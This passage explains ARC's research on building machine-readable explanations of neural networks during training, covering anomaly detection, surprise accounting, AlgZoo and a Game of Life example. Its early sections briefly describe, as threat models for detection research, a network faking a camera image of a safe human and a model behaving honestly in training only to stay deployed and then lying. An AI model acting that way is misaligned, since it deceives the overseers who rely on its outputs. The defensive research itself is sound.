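# Learning Explanations of Neural Networks During Training

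## What it means to explain a network, and when the explanation could be found

Learning explanations during training is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano. ARC wants one program to build a precise account of how a neural network works while the network is being trained, using about as much computation as the training itself. Another would then use the account to calculate how often the network will do something harmful, even if no test has caught it doing so. Nobody has yet managed this for a fully trained network.

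### Parameters, training and untested inputs

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes numbers that encode an input, such as a sentence or an image, and puts them through layers of multiplications and additions, with a simple nonlinear step after each layer, to produce a prediction or an action. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its parameters, or weights. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them.

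Training sets these values. Developers start with random ones and choose a loss, a score that is high when the network's outputs are bad. Gradient descent then calculates, for every parameter at once, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on a batch of examples. It shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new examples for a very large number of steps. This produces a network that does well on the examples, but it doesn't explain why the network does well.

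Developers can test the network, but if it passes a million tests, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it fails less than about three times in a million. A system that handles a billion requests could still fail three thousand times. Even this estimate assumes that the requests come from the same source as the tests. If the network did well in testing for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere, the results may not predict how it behaves there.

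### A face on the camera

Christiano illustrates the problem with a camera. Suppose a network predicts what the camera will show if people follow a given plan, and it predicts a smiling human face. The network could reach that prediction by representing a person in front of the lens and calculating how light reflects off them, or by representing somebody tampering with the camera so that it displays a picture of a face. The predicted pixels are the same in both cases, so anyone who chooses plans by the predicted picture cannot tell a plan that keeps people safe from one that fakes their safety. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is ARC's name for the general problem of finding out facts that a network's internal calculation reflects but its outputs do not reveal.

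An explanation of the network could separate the two cases if it were specific enough. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, a post from late 2022, Christiano gives a deliberately oversimplified example in which one neuron (a single intermediate number in the calculation) is high whenever a person stands before the camera, and its high value leads the network to predict a face. That neuron is then part of the explanation for ordinary face predictions. If the network predicts a face on some new input while the neuron stays low, that explanation does not cover the case, and something else produced the prediction. Christiano does not expect real networks to contain a tidy "human neuron", but he thinks the argument holds however tangled the representation is, because finding the representation is the hard part either way.

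In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano turned this into a procedure called mechanistic anomaly detection. The procedure finds an explanation for a network's behavior on trusted inputs, then checks whether the same explanation accounts for the behavior on each new input. Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, which flags inputs that look odd, it would flag inputs that the network handles oddly, even if they look normal. He hoped it would also catch a network that predicts honestly in training only because doing so keeps it in use, then gives false answers after deployment.

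Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has yet turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly set it aside to work on the more basic problem of explaining why a network gets a low loss.

### Explanations for a machine to read

ARC does not use "explanation" to mean a proof. A proof about a network has to bound every possible interaction between its parts, including those that make no difference, and mathematicians find it very hard to prove that something has no hidden pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of pi are zeros, though a tenth is the sensible guess because no known pattern favors any digit.

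ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* builds on that kind of reasoning. A heuristic explanation is a formal, machine-readable account of why a computation behaves as it does. It supports a best guess, assuming there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. New evidence can overturn the guess. For example, if someone discovered that zeros become rarer after the trillionth digit of pi, the guess that a tenth of the digits are zeros would have to be abandoned. Confidence in the guess therefore depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for structure, because a careless search can miss evidence that the guess is wrong.

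The algorithm that uses the explanation is the estimator. ARC writes it as $\mathbb{G}$ and treats the explanation as advice, a term from complexity theory for an extra input string that helps an algorithm along. The symbol for the advice is π, which here has nothing to do with circles. If $M_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, and $D$ is the distribution that its inputs $x$ come from, then the aim, leaving out a setting for the desired accuracy, is

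$$\mathbb{G}(\theta, \pi) \approx \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[M_\theta(x)],$$

where the right-hand side is the network's average output. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the advice may be about as long as the list of parameters itself, up to a constant factor.

ARC requires the result to be a mechanistic estimate, meaning one deduced from the network's weights and structure, though it acknowledges that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer's working rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior, and he applies it as strictly to single neurons as to the whole network. Sampling, the obvious alternative, breaks this rule because it runs the network on random inputs and averages the results.

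Sampling and mechanistic estimation can give very different answers. Suppose a network's inputs are strings of 100 bits, and the explanation so far gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0. Someone tries a hundred inputs, and every output is 1. Sampling then gives an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator returns $100/2^{100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-29}$, because it counts the hundred outputs it has checked and leaves all the others at 0. If the network does output 1 everywhere, the mechanistic estimate is far too low. ARC replies that a network which always outputs 1 must do so for a reason, that a short explanation of the reason exists, and that the estimator should return 1 only when it has that explanation. This rule seems perverse for a harmless network, but it makes more sense for one that training has pushed hard toward looking good on whatever inputs people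 try.

People don't need to understand the explanation. ARC expects that it could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, since only the estimator has to use it. Most interpretability research, by contrast, looks for a partial understanding that a person can grasp. Christiano argued in 2022 that requiring "any explanation at all" is much less demanding than requiring one that people can understand. He also conceded that the formal requirement might make the task harder again, because an explanation that seems right to a researcher may not be a valid heuristic argument.

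### Three events, each one in a million

ARC mainly wants to use these explanations to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose developers build a detector, perhaps out of other language models, that takes a network's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They would like to know how often it returns 1, and to train the network until that rate is acceptably low. If they relied on sampling, they would have to wait for catastrophes to occur in the sample.

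Now suppose that the detector returns 1 only when three separate conditions hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that the structure of the network and its inputs makes the three independent. Then

$$\Pr[\text{catastrophe}] = 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Plain sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to find a single case. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each of the three conditions separately, using about a million runs for each, and multiply the results. These estimates are rough, because a million runs produce only one hit on average. A hundred million runs per condition would bring each estimate to within about 10 percent, and the total would still be negligible compared with $10^{18}$.

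The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the chance of catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher, but measuring each condition separately would give the same results. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what happens inside the network. The example is also only partly mechanistic by Winer's rule, because it still samples each condition. ARC hopes to do better by explaining the conditions too.

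An estimate of the probability of something so rare can have a tiny absolute error and still be uninformative. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a beginner's account on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a combination lock. Guessing that a random combination has zero chance of opening the lock is almost perfect in absolute terms, though the guess takes no work and rests on no evidence. Zero is also close to the probability of a catastrophe whether the true figure is $10^{-9}$ or $10^{-18}$ per use, but over a trillion uses the first means about a thousand catastrophes and the second almost certainly none.

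### After training or during it

Most research of this kind is post-hoc interpretability, in which people take a trained network and try to find out how it works. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical use.

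ARC proposes searching for the explanation during training. While gradient descent adjusts the parameters θ, a second search adjusts the advice π so that it continues to explain the network as the network changes. When training introduces a new piece of structure, the second search adds a matching piece to the explanation. Together, the two searches take some modest multiple of the compute needed for training alone. At the end, the developers give the network and its explanation to the estimator, obtain a probability of catastrophe, and train the network further to lower that probability.

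Explaining a network may not require watching its training. In 2022 Christiano wrote that the weights "screen off" the training process: the network does what it does because of its weights and its inputs, so it should be possible to explain any behavior without mentioning where the weights came from. But this is a claim about what an explanation has to contain, and finding one may be much harder. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from the finished code except what it outputs. Winer points out that if a network's weights could hide their workings like that, studying them after training would be hopeless, but someone who watched the structure form might still have a record of it. The other argument for starting early compares the effort of finding an explanation with the effort of finding the network itself.

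Finding π would still be expensive. Alignment researchers call the extra cost of training a model safely, as a share of the ordinary cost, the alignment tax. If finding π takes as much computation as finding θ, the tax is 100 percent, which ARC calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". A company racing its rivals might not consider a doubled training bill small. The 100 percent figure also excludes the cost of running the estimator and training against its results.

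A larger gap is that no one knows in general how to spot new structure in the weights and write it down as advice. Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type" that it fully understands, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

### From 2022 to 2026

ARC's first report posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and considered many possible solutions. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* reports that ARC has since dropped most of them. During 2022, ARC turned to defining heuristic explanations. Christiano published the post on mechanistic anomaly detection on 25 November of that year. In a post from the same few weeks on whether explanations can be found efficiently, he first suggested "searching for the explanation in parallel with searching for the model". He called finding explanations the natural candidate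 for the plan's main technical risk, and said he had neither a strong argument that it was feasible in the worst case nor a compelling counterexample. He expected to devote about 30 percent of ARC's research effort to it. A later ARC sketch proposed giving the explanation its own adjustable parameters and tuning them by gradient descent while the model trains.

For some years ARC had no agreed test of whether an estimate was good enough. It tried estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models, where a method inspired by heuristic explanations beat plain sampling but not a direct search for inputs that trigger those outputs. The team then turned to simpler networks with random weights, as ARC's Jacob Hilton describes in the talk *Low probability estimation*. This work led to the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator with suitable advice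 can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same compute. Competing with sampling became ARC's central goal in 2025. The formal statement of the proposal is the train-and-explain conjecture, a version of the principle in which an algorithm must find the advice using an amount of compute comparable to training.

Christiano had meanwhile gone to run AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. In 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director, the post he held when Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed him that November for *Paul Christiano*. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On his return he thought it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but he gave less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the networks.

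## Small finished networks explained by hand

If people could work out how a finished network operates, there would be less need to build an explanation during training. ARC has tried this on networks small enough to print on a page or two. Its *AlgZoo*, which Jacob Hilton published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC got stuck on the next one it worked on seriously, which has 432.

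ARC released AlgZoo because it thinks interpretability researchers have put too much effort into understanding parts of enormous models and too little into understanding the whole of slightly complex ones. A language model can easily do every task in the collection, so researchers will probably have to explain networks like these before they can fully explain a language model.

### The task and the two scores

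The networks come in four families, one for each task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. Given 4, 9, 1, 7, the right answer is the fourth position. These are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a list one number at a time and keep a short row of numbers, the hidden state, as a memory. For a list $x_0, \ldots, x_{n-1}$ the whole calculation is

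$$h_0 = 0, \qquad h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t), \qquad \text{scores} = W^{oh} h_n.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Of the three grids of parameters, $W^{hi}$ brings in the new number, $W^{hh}$ updates the memory, and $W^{oh}$ turns the final memory into one score for each position. The network's answer is the position with the highest score.

For ARC, explaining such a network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, which in practice is its accuracy on lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. For example, before any analysis, the obvious estimate for a network that chooses among ten positions is 10 percent. ARC therefore has two ways to score estimates.

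The simpler score compares the estimate's squared error with that of sampling with the same compute. If a network is right 95.3 percent of the time, testing it on a thousand random lists typically gives an accuracy that is off by about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic method that uses as much compute as those thousand runs should come at least as close. Any method could get one network right by luck, so ARC averages the error over several networks, produced either by retraining from different random starts or by adding noise to the weights, which takes less compute.

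The other score is surprise accounting, which ARC introduced in 2024. It measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves standing, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing the way someone called it:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts the facts in the explanation that could have been otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the behavior still is given those facts.

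ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which outputs TRUE on all 256 possible combinations. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all coming up TRUE, which is 256 bits of surprise. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit, but an OR of random inputs is TRUE three quarters of the time, so the total of explanation and remaining surprise falls to about 107 bits. Describing a regular pattern in the NOT gates takes 15 more bits and reduces the surprise by almost exactly as much, so the total stays at about 107. It takes another 7 bits to state that each AND in the top half of the circuit has an OR in the same place in the bottom half, and the reverse. Together the two patterns make the bottom half the exact negation of the top half. The last gate therefore takes the OR of a value and its negation, which is always TRUE,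 so no surprise remains and the total is the 23 bits of explanation.

Surprise accounting also gives a criterion for when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. By the same reasoning, a plain lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorized facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

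### Ten parameters, step by step

The smallest network that ARC works through has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, so the second-largest number is just the smaller one. ARC wrote a perfect version of it by hand:

$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the list is 3, 5. After the first number, the memory holds (3, 0), because ReLU turns the second neuron's −3 into 0. At the next step, the first neuron receives −3 + 5 = 2 and the second receives 3 − 5 = −2, so the memory becomes (2, 0). The scores are 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the position of the 3. For any list, the two neurons finish with $\max(0, x_1 - x_0)$ and $\max(0, x_0 - x_1)$, and the larger value always corresponds to the position of the smaller number.

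Gradient descent found a network close to this one but slightly off. ARC begins by rescaling its neurons so that the input weights are exactly 1 and −1, which leaves every output unchanged. Next it checks the signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four weights in $W^{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size. From these facts alone it can prove that the second score minus the first always has the form

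$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1, \qquad a_0, a_1 > 0,$$

with different values of $a_0$ and $a_1$ in each of six wedges of the plane of possible inputs. The network is right when Δ is negative for $x_1 > x_0$ and positive for $x_0 > x_1$. In four of the wedges this follows from knowing which coefficient is larger. The line $x_0 = x_1$ runs through the other two, so there the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they are, to within about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048.

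The small mismatch determines the error rate. It tilts the network's dividing line away from the true one by 1/4,096 of a radian in each of those two wedges, so the network errs on directions spanning 1/2,048 of a radian in total. A full turn is 2π radians and random inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so the network should fail about once in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 lists. This is very close to the measured rate. ARC calculated the predicted rate in a handful of operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

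The rescaling adds no surprise, since it would work for any network of this form. The 14 checks on signs and sizes add 14 bits, the four comparisons add 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each. The total is 40 bits. ARC thinks this "plausibly matches" the optimization that went into training, because training probably had to push the nearly equal coefficients together, but it did not measure the amount of optimization. That amount can be no more than the number of bits needed to store the weights, which would be 320 if each parameter takes up 32.

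### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking wedges one by one works for the ten-parameter network, but the number of regions grows exponentially as a network takes more steps. ARC does not accept a pure case-by-case check for the 32-parameter network, which has four neurons and takes three numbers as input, because it is too deep. Instead, ARC found approximate symmetries in the weights and used them to treat many cases together. The resulting estimates roughly match sampling for the same compute. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, though it is less sure than with the ten-parameter one. The analysis also helped ARC build a better network by hand, with 99.99 percent accuracy compared with 98.5 percent for the trained network.

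The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC looked for neurons with a recognizable function. Neuron 2 roughly tracks the largest number so far, one step late. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded that earlier maximum. Neuron 7 uses both to calculate the largest number so far minus the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 calculate nearly the same thing, but each leaves out one recent number when taking the maximum. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for the task because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then equals the second largest. ARC used this idea to design a 22-neuron network that calculates all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99 percent accuracy.

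But the trained network is different. ARC has described five of its neurons, but only approximately, and hasn't worked out how the errors add up. These errors matter more as the neurons get more complex. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that make them hard to explain this way, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its own design. So it has no competitive estimate of the 95.3 percent. ARC says that matching sampling on this network, or on most of the larger ones in AlgZoo, would be a major research breakthrough, and it has posed the 432-parameter case as a public challenge.

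Several people have taken it up. In the comments under *AlgZoo*, one reader published a notebook showing that four neurons closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2 percent of the variation in those neurons, though only about 95 percent for some subsets. The reader called this far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. Much of the explanation also comes from fitting observed activity, which isn't allowed in a mechanistic estimate.

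Another reader, Martin Keane, published code that works out which neurons are active after a large number arrives. That pattern is quite stable, so the network's remaining steps collapse into a single linear map for each pair of positions that the largest and second-largest numbers can occupy. When asked in the thread to turn the argument into an estimate of accuracy, Keane posted the code but was unsure whether it did what was asked. It describes the network's dynamics in detail but doesn't estimate how often the network is right.

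The boldest claim has no public evidence to support it. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano's 2026 post, a reader claimed to have calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, exactly matching the sampled figure. The code is in a private repository, and an AI model, Fable, wrote the summary that the reader posted. The exact match is also a reason for doubt. Sampling would need tens of billions of runs to be reliable to six decimal places, so the match suggests that both numbers came from the same set of sampled lists. Christiano had written earlier in the thread that explaining the AlgoZoo networks "would be a huge milestone for us".

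### Proofs for a larger network

In an earlier project, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used a stricter standard, formal proof. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A transformer uses attention, a step that sets how much each item in the input contributes to the output. In these networks, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller whole number, and the network copies what it attends to, so it usually outputs the largest number.

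The team turned this understanding into 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy. The crudest runs a network on all 17 million possible lists. It guarantees the true average accuracy, 99.92 percent, and takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. Since the mechanism barely depends on the order of the numbers, a shorter proof can check only lists with at most three distinct numbers and assume the worst about the rest. This takes $2^{25}$ operations, about four million times fewer, and still guarantees 95.31 percent. Reducing the computation further weakened the guarantee much more. A proof that took 16 times fewer operations than this one could guarantee only 70.2 percent, and one variant that needed little computation guaranteed about three correct answers in a million.

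Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, as the team had hoped. But these proofs also had to assume the worst case for small interactions that nobody could explain. In practice the interactions may mostly cancel out, but their worst-case effect grows quickly as it passes from one part of the network to another.

ARC, which supported the project, concluded that proofs were unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same transformer that roughly follows the $2^{25}$-operation proof but estimates the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy.

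### Why hand analysis may not scale

ARC's post about the network it could not fully explain credits six researchers besides Hilton. GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many parameters as that network. Even at one second per parameter, one person would need more than 5,500 years of nonstop work to go through them all.

This arithmetic is too simple, because people don't work through networks one parameter at a time. The transformers that Gross and colleagues analyzed have about 8,300 parameters each, far more than anything in AlgZoo, yet standard methods revealed their main mechanism because one strong pattern accounts for most of their behavior. The effort needed to explain a network depends on how many separate pieces of structure it contains and how tangled they are. Some researchers train networks with few connections to make them easier to read, but ordinary training doesn't limit connections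 this way. ARC was unable to explain 11 tangled neurons.

Even a finished explanation might be too long for anyone to read, since ARC expects it could be as large as the network. Requiring a readable explanation makes the problem harder, as the 432-parameter network shows. The leave-one-out idea is easy to follow and good enough to design a more accurate network, but it does not give the trained network's error rate, which also depends on neurons that nobody has managed to describe. Those neurons may have no short, readable description.

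When a reader of *Returning to ARC* asked about chess programs, Christiano said an unreadable explanation would let an estimator calculate how often a program wins from a given position, using less compute than playing the games out. The estimator would never output the statement that the program "is not trying", but its estimate of the chance of winning would be lower in positions where the program doesn't try.

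### Settling for partial understanding

Many interpretability researchers would reply that safety doesn't require a full account. If someone finds one mechanism by which a model deceives its users, the developer can act on it even if the rest of the network remains unexplained. ARC says that partial success at estimating rare failures could bring practical benefits. In a comment on ARC's research overview, a critic who liked its ideas asked for a less ambitious program that would give up on a "universal theory of interpretability" and would test and improve the assumptions people make when they analyze a network. Someone on ARC's side replied that this was probably the best critique of the agenda since the work on heuristic explanations began.

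Partial understanding helps find problems, but it's much weaker evidence that none remain. In the Boolean circuit, someone who had noticed the final OR gate and the pattern of NOT gates would have 16 of the 23 bits of the explanation. They would still expect the circuit to output FALSE on 22 percent of inputs, when it never does. An estimate of a one-in-a-billion failure could go wrong in the same way if the missing structure is what causes the failure. So the reply works for developers who want to catch more faults than they do now, but not for ARC, which wants to quantify the faults that remain.

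### Handing the work to AI agents

The other reply is that the shortage of human labor may not last. AI agents can already form hypotheses about a network, write code to test them, and try again. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave this job to agents built on four language models. They tested the agents on 84 circuits, which are small groups of network parts that together perform a task. The circuits came from networks that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. The best agents identified the general role of 79 percent of the parts and the overall task of 83 percent of the circuits. Their descriptions of what each part does were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

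These cases were easy in some ways, since the agents knew which parts to study and the average circuit had only two parts. The stronger models usually started with sensible hypotheses but made mistakes when testing them. For instance, nearly half of the code that GPT-5.4 ran failed with an error. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of ten parts in a harder example, a circuit for adding three numbers inside the language model Llama-3-8B.

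Agreement with human experts is an unreliable test of an explanation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with published ones and found them competitive. But the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorized at least one of the published answers, and it could guess others from superficial cues. The agent did not do consistently better when it designed its own experiments than when it was given a fixed set of results. Some of the human answers were also doubtful. Researchers had labeled one component a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 texts, the previous token got the most attention only 42 percent of the time.

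Developers have since released much stronger models than either study used, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field from November, reports that the better tools now available for looking inside networks give interpretability agents no clear gains. These tools include activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

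Agents tend to do better when a program can score their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten faults that public benchmarks can measure, and the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. AlgZoo work can be scored this way too, because a program can check whether an estimate beats sampling without anyone judging whether an English description sounds right. The 432-parameter challenge is therefore a fairer test of the reply than agreement with published explanations. ARC is hiring an engineer to automate its own research as quickly as possible.

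An agent that solved the challenge would answer the objection about human labor, at least for small networks. It would still need to find explanations using a reasonable amount of compute as the networks grew. Christiano thinks ARC should be prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training does.

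## Gliders in the Game of Life: the argument from search cost

Christiano's original reason for thinking that explanations could scale as well as training does was that finding a network's explanation shouldn't take much more searching than finding the network. He made this argument in late 2022 and tried it out on the Game of Life, a mathematical game that John Conway devised in 1970. The game is a good test because people already know the explanation the search is supposed to find.

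### Two sensors on a diagonal

The game runs on an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbors, counting diagonals. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. Some consequences of these rules took people decades to find. *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (2023) completed a proof that, for every number of steps, some pattern repeats after exactly that many. Around 2000, no pattern was known for twelve of those numbers, and patterns for the last two, 19 and 41, were found only after years of computer search.

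The glider is a much simpler pattern, with five live cells:

```
. # .
. . #
# # #
```

In empty space, the same shape reappears after four steps, one cell further right and one cell further down.

In *Finding gliders in the game of life*, Christiano (2022) imagines scientists who know none of this. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each reports whether its cell is alive. Each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of steps. If the two were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 percent of steps. The scientists see this "A-B pattern" a hundred times as often. They guess that some object travels from A to B and name it a glider, without knowing what it looks like.

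Next, they train a model to generate sensor readings like those they recorded. Suppose the resulting model simulates the game. It uses random bits to fill a large grid, with 10 percent of the cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps, and outputs what the two sensors would report. A-B patterns are as common in its output as in the real readings, so something inside it must correspond to gliders. When a reader asked whether the scientists need to know the rules of the game, Christiano replied that they don't at the start, but they do know how their model works. Developers are in a similar position with a neural network, since they can see all the arithmetic but don't know what it represents.

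### From coincidence to gliders

The crudest estimate of the rate of A-B patterns from the model's workings treats every cell as independent. A cell starts with a 10 percent chance of being alive, and the estimate correctly gives 5 percent after one step. After two steps it gives about 0.75 percent, which is much too low because live cells cluster together by then. The estimate soon falls almost to zero, while a real grid keeps some scattered, stable debris called ash. The more important flaw for this purpose is that treating cells as independent makes the two sensors independent too, so the estimate treats A-B patterns as coincidences.

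Christiano improves the crude estimate by describing one way an A-B pattern can arise. For each cell of the grid, the random start has about a 0.004 percent chance of containing a glider's five cells. He doesn't derive this figure, but it matches $4 \times 0.1^5$, which counts the four shapes a glider takes as it moves and ignores the cells that have to be empty. The crude estimate implies that the glider's path will probably be clear. If the glider starts on the right diagonal, applying the rules shows that it will set off A, then B 100 steps later. A-B patterns should therefore occur on about 0.004 percent of steps.

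This estimate is forty times the rate for coincidences, but less than half the observed 0.01 percent. Christiano calls it "still not very good", though it is a small example of a heuristic explanation. It leaves out gliders that form after the start, which lowers the estimate, and underestimates the ash in the gliders' way, which raises it.

The scientists can also use the explanation to sort individual cases. The explanation relies on a glider appearing and nothing getting in its way. Given a new A-B pattern, a program can look inside the model and check whether both happened. If one glider set off A and another set off B, the check fails, even though the sensor readings are the same. This is how Christiano wanted mechanistic anomaly detection to work in neural networks.

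The check has problems even in this small world. Suppose gliders account for 99.99 percent of the correlation between the sensors and another pattern, the acorn, accounts for the rest. An explanation that covers both would let acorns pass as normal. Christiano proposes flagging a case if any explanation that covers nearly all of the correlation, say 99.9 percent, leaves that case out. But this rule can be too strict. In the explanation, gliders come from the random start, so the check would flag a real glider produced by a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders. Christiano suggested looking for the latest event that caused both sensors to fire, but he was "just not sure if it will work".

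### Searching for both at once

So far, a person who already knew about gliders has supplied the explanation. In ARC's post on whether explanations can be found efficiently, Christiano argued that a program might find explanations by itself, using about as much computation as it takes to find the model. He assumed that someone had already defined explanations formally and built a program to score them, which ARC had not done.

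He began with "a very simple hope" that an explanation has no more parameters than the model. For GPT-3, this would mean that 175 billion parameters are enough to explain why, for example, the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated in its output. If it takes 10,000 bits to specify a model, an exhaustive search for it has $2^{10{,}000}$ possibilities to try. An explanation of at most 10,000 bits has no more possibilities, so finding it the same way takes no longer, as long as scoring an explanation takes no longer than testing a model.

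Nobody could carry out a search that long, since $2^{10{,}000}$ has more than 3,000 digits. Local search is more realistic. It starts with a poor model, tries small random changes, keeps one that lowers the loss, and repeats. Suppose it reaches the same 10,000-bit model in 1,000 steps, and that each step takes 10 bits to specify. Finding the right 10 bits takes about $2^{10}$, or 1,024, trials, so the two searches compare like this:

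$$1{,}000 \times 2^{10} \approx 10^{6} \qquad \text{against} \qquad 2^{10{,}000} \approx 10^{3{,}010}.$$

Local search finds the model in about a million trials because each step keeps what the earlier steps found. An explanation of the finished model could be as short as the model and still be impossible to find, if the search had to get all 10,000 bits right at once. Christiano's condition for local search therefore requires that, at every step N, if there is a good explanation of the model, it can be turned into a good explanation at step N+1 by a change no larger than the change to the model.

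This is the main argument for searching during training instead of afterward, but it depends on every step needing only a small change to the explanation. If just one of the thousand steps needs a 50-bit change, that step takes about $10^{15}$ trials, a billion times as many as the whole search for the model.

The search for the explanation also has to start when training starts, or it has no earlier explanation to build on. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, raised the possibility that a company might stop training models from scratch and only train an old one further. He thought this could be fatal to the plan unless ARC persuaded the company to start again with a new model.

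### Rules shorter than their consequences

Christiano then pointed out that the simple hope fails in the Game of Life. Its rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a correlation between two sensors might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. Such patterns can be arbitrarily large, so an explanation can be arbitrarily longer than the rules. Gliders are a mild case. Christiano treats them as more complex than the rules, but a glider fits in a three-by-three square, and nine bits are enough to record which of those cells are alive.

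His fix counts the compute needed to run the model as well as the compute needed to find it. Gliders can cause a strong correlation only because the grid is large enough for them to appear often by chance. A program that uses as much compute to look at random cells as the model uses to simulate them should therefore find gliders about as quickly as the model does.

Some illustrative arithmetic, which is not Christiano's, shows how cheap this could be. Take a window of five by five cells with a glider in the middle and an empty border one cell wide. Five particular cells have to be alive and the other 20 dead. The glider can travel in four directions and has four shapes in each, so at 10 percent density the probability is

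$$16 \times 0.1^{5} \times 0.9^{20} \approx \frac{1}{50{,}000}.$$

A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells would start with about 20 such gliders. Some would soon hit live cells just outside the border.

A program could search for gliders by generating random five-by-five patches, placing each one on a small empty field, and running it for four steps to see whether the same shape turns up one cell away on the diagonal. On a field of 13 by 13 cells, each test takes 676 cell updates. Finding a glider takes about 50,000 tests, or about 34 million updates, compared with a billion for one run of the model on the large grid. This test relies on a good guess, that the explanation is a shape that moves. A program without that guess might have to follow each patch for the full 100 steps on a field of 40 by 40 cells, which would take about as many updates as eight runs of the model. Even that is much less computation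 than training, which runs a model a very large number of times.

The repair also handles Christiano's example of 250 cells, at least when the start is random. At 10 percent density, the probability that 250 particular cells are all alive is $10^{-250}$, so no such pattern will ever be present at the start of a random grid. It could matter only if many different starts developed into it, and then a program that checked enough runs would detect it.

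Relying on common patterns is a problem, though, for ARC's larger aim of estimating the chance of failures that may occur once in a billion uses. A search like this finds the mechanisms behind behavior that is common in training, but a search of practical length might never find the mechanism behind such a rare failure. Anomaly detection could still flag the failure when it happened, because the explanation wouldn't cover it. To estimate its probability in advance, the explanation would have to include the mechanism, or at least the more common parts that combine to produce it.

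### What gradient descent changes

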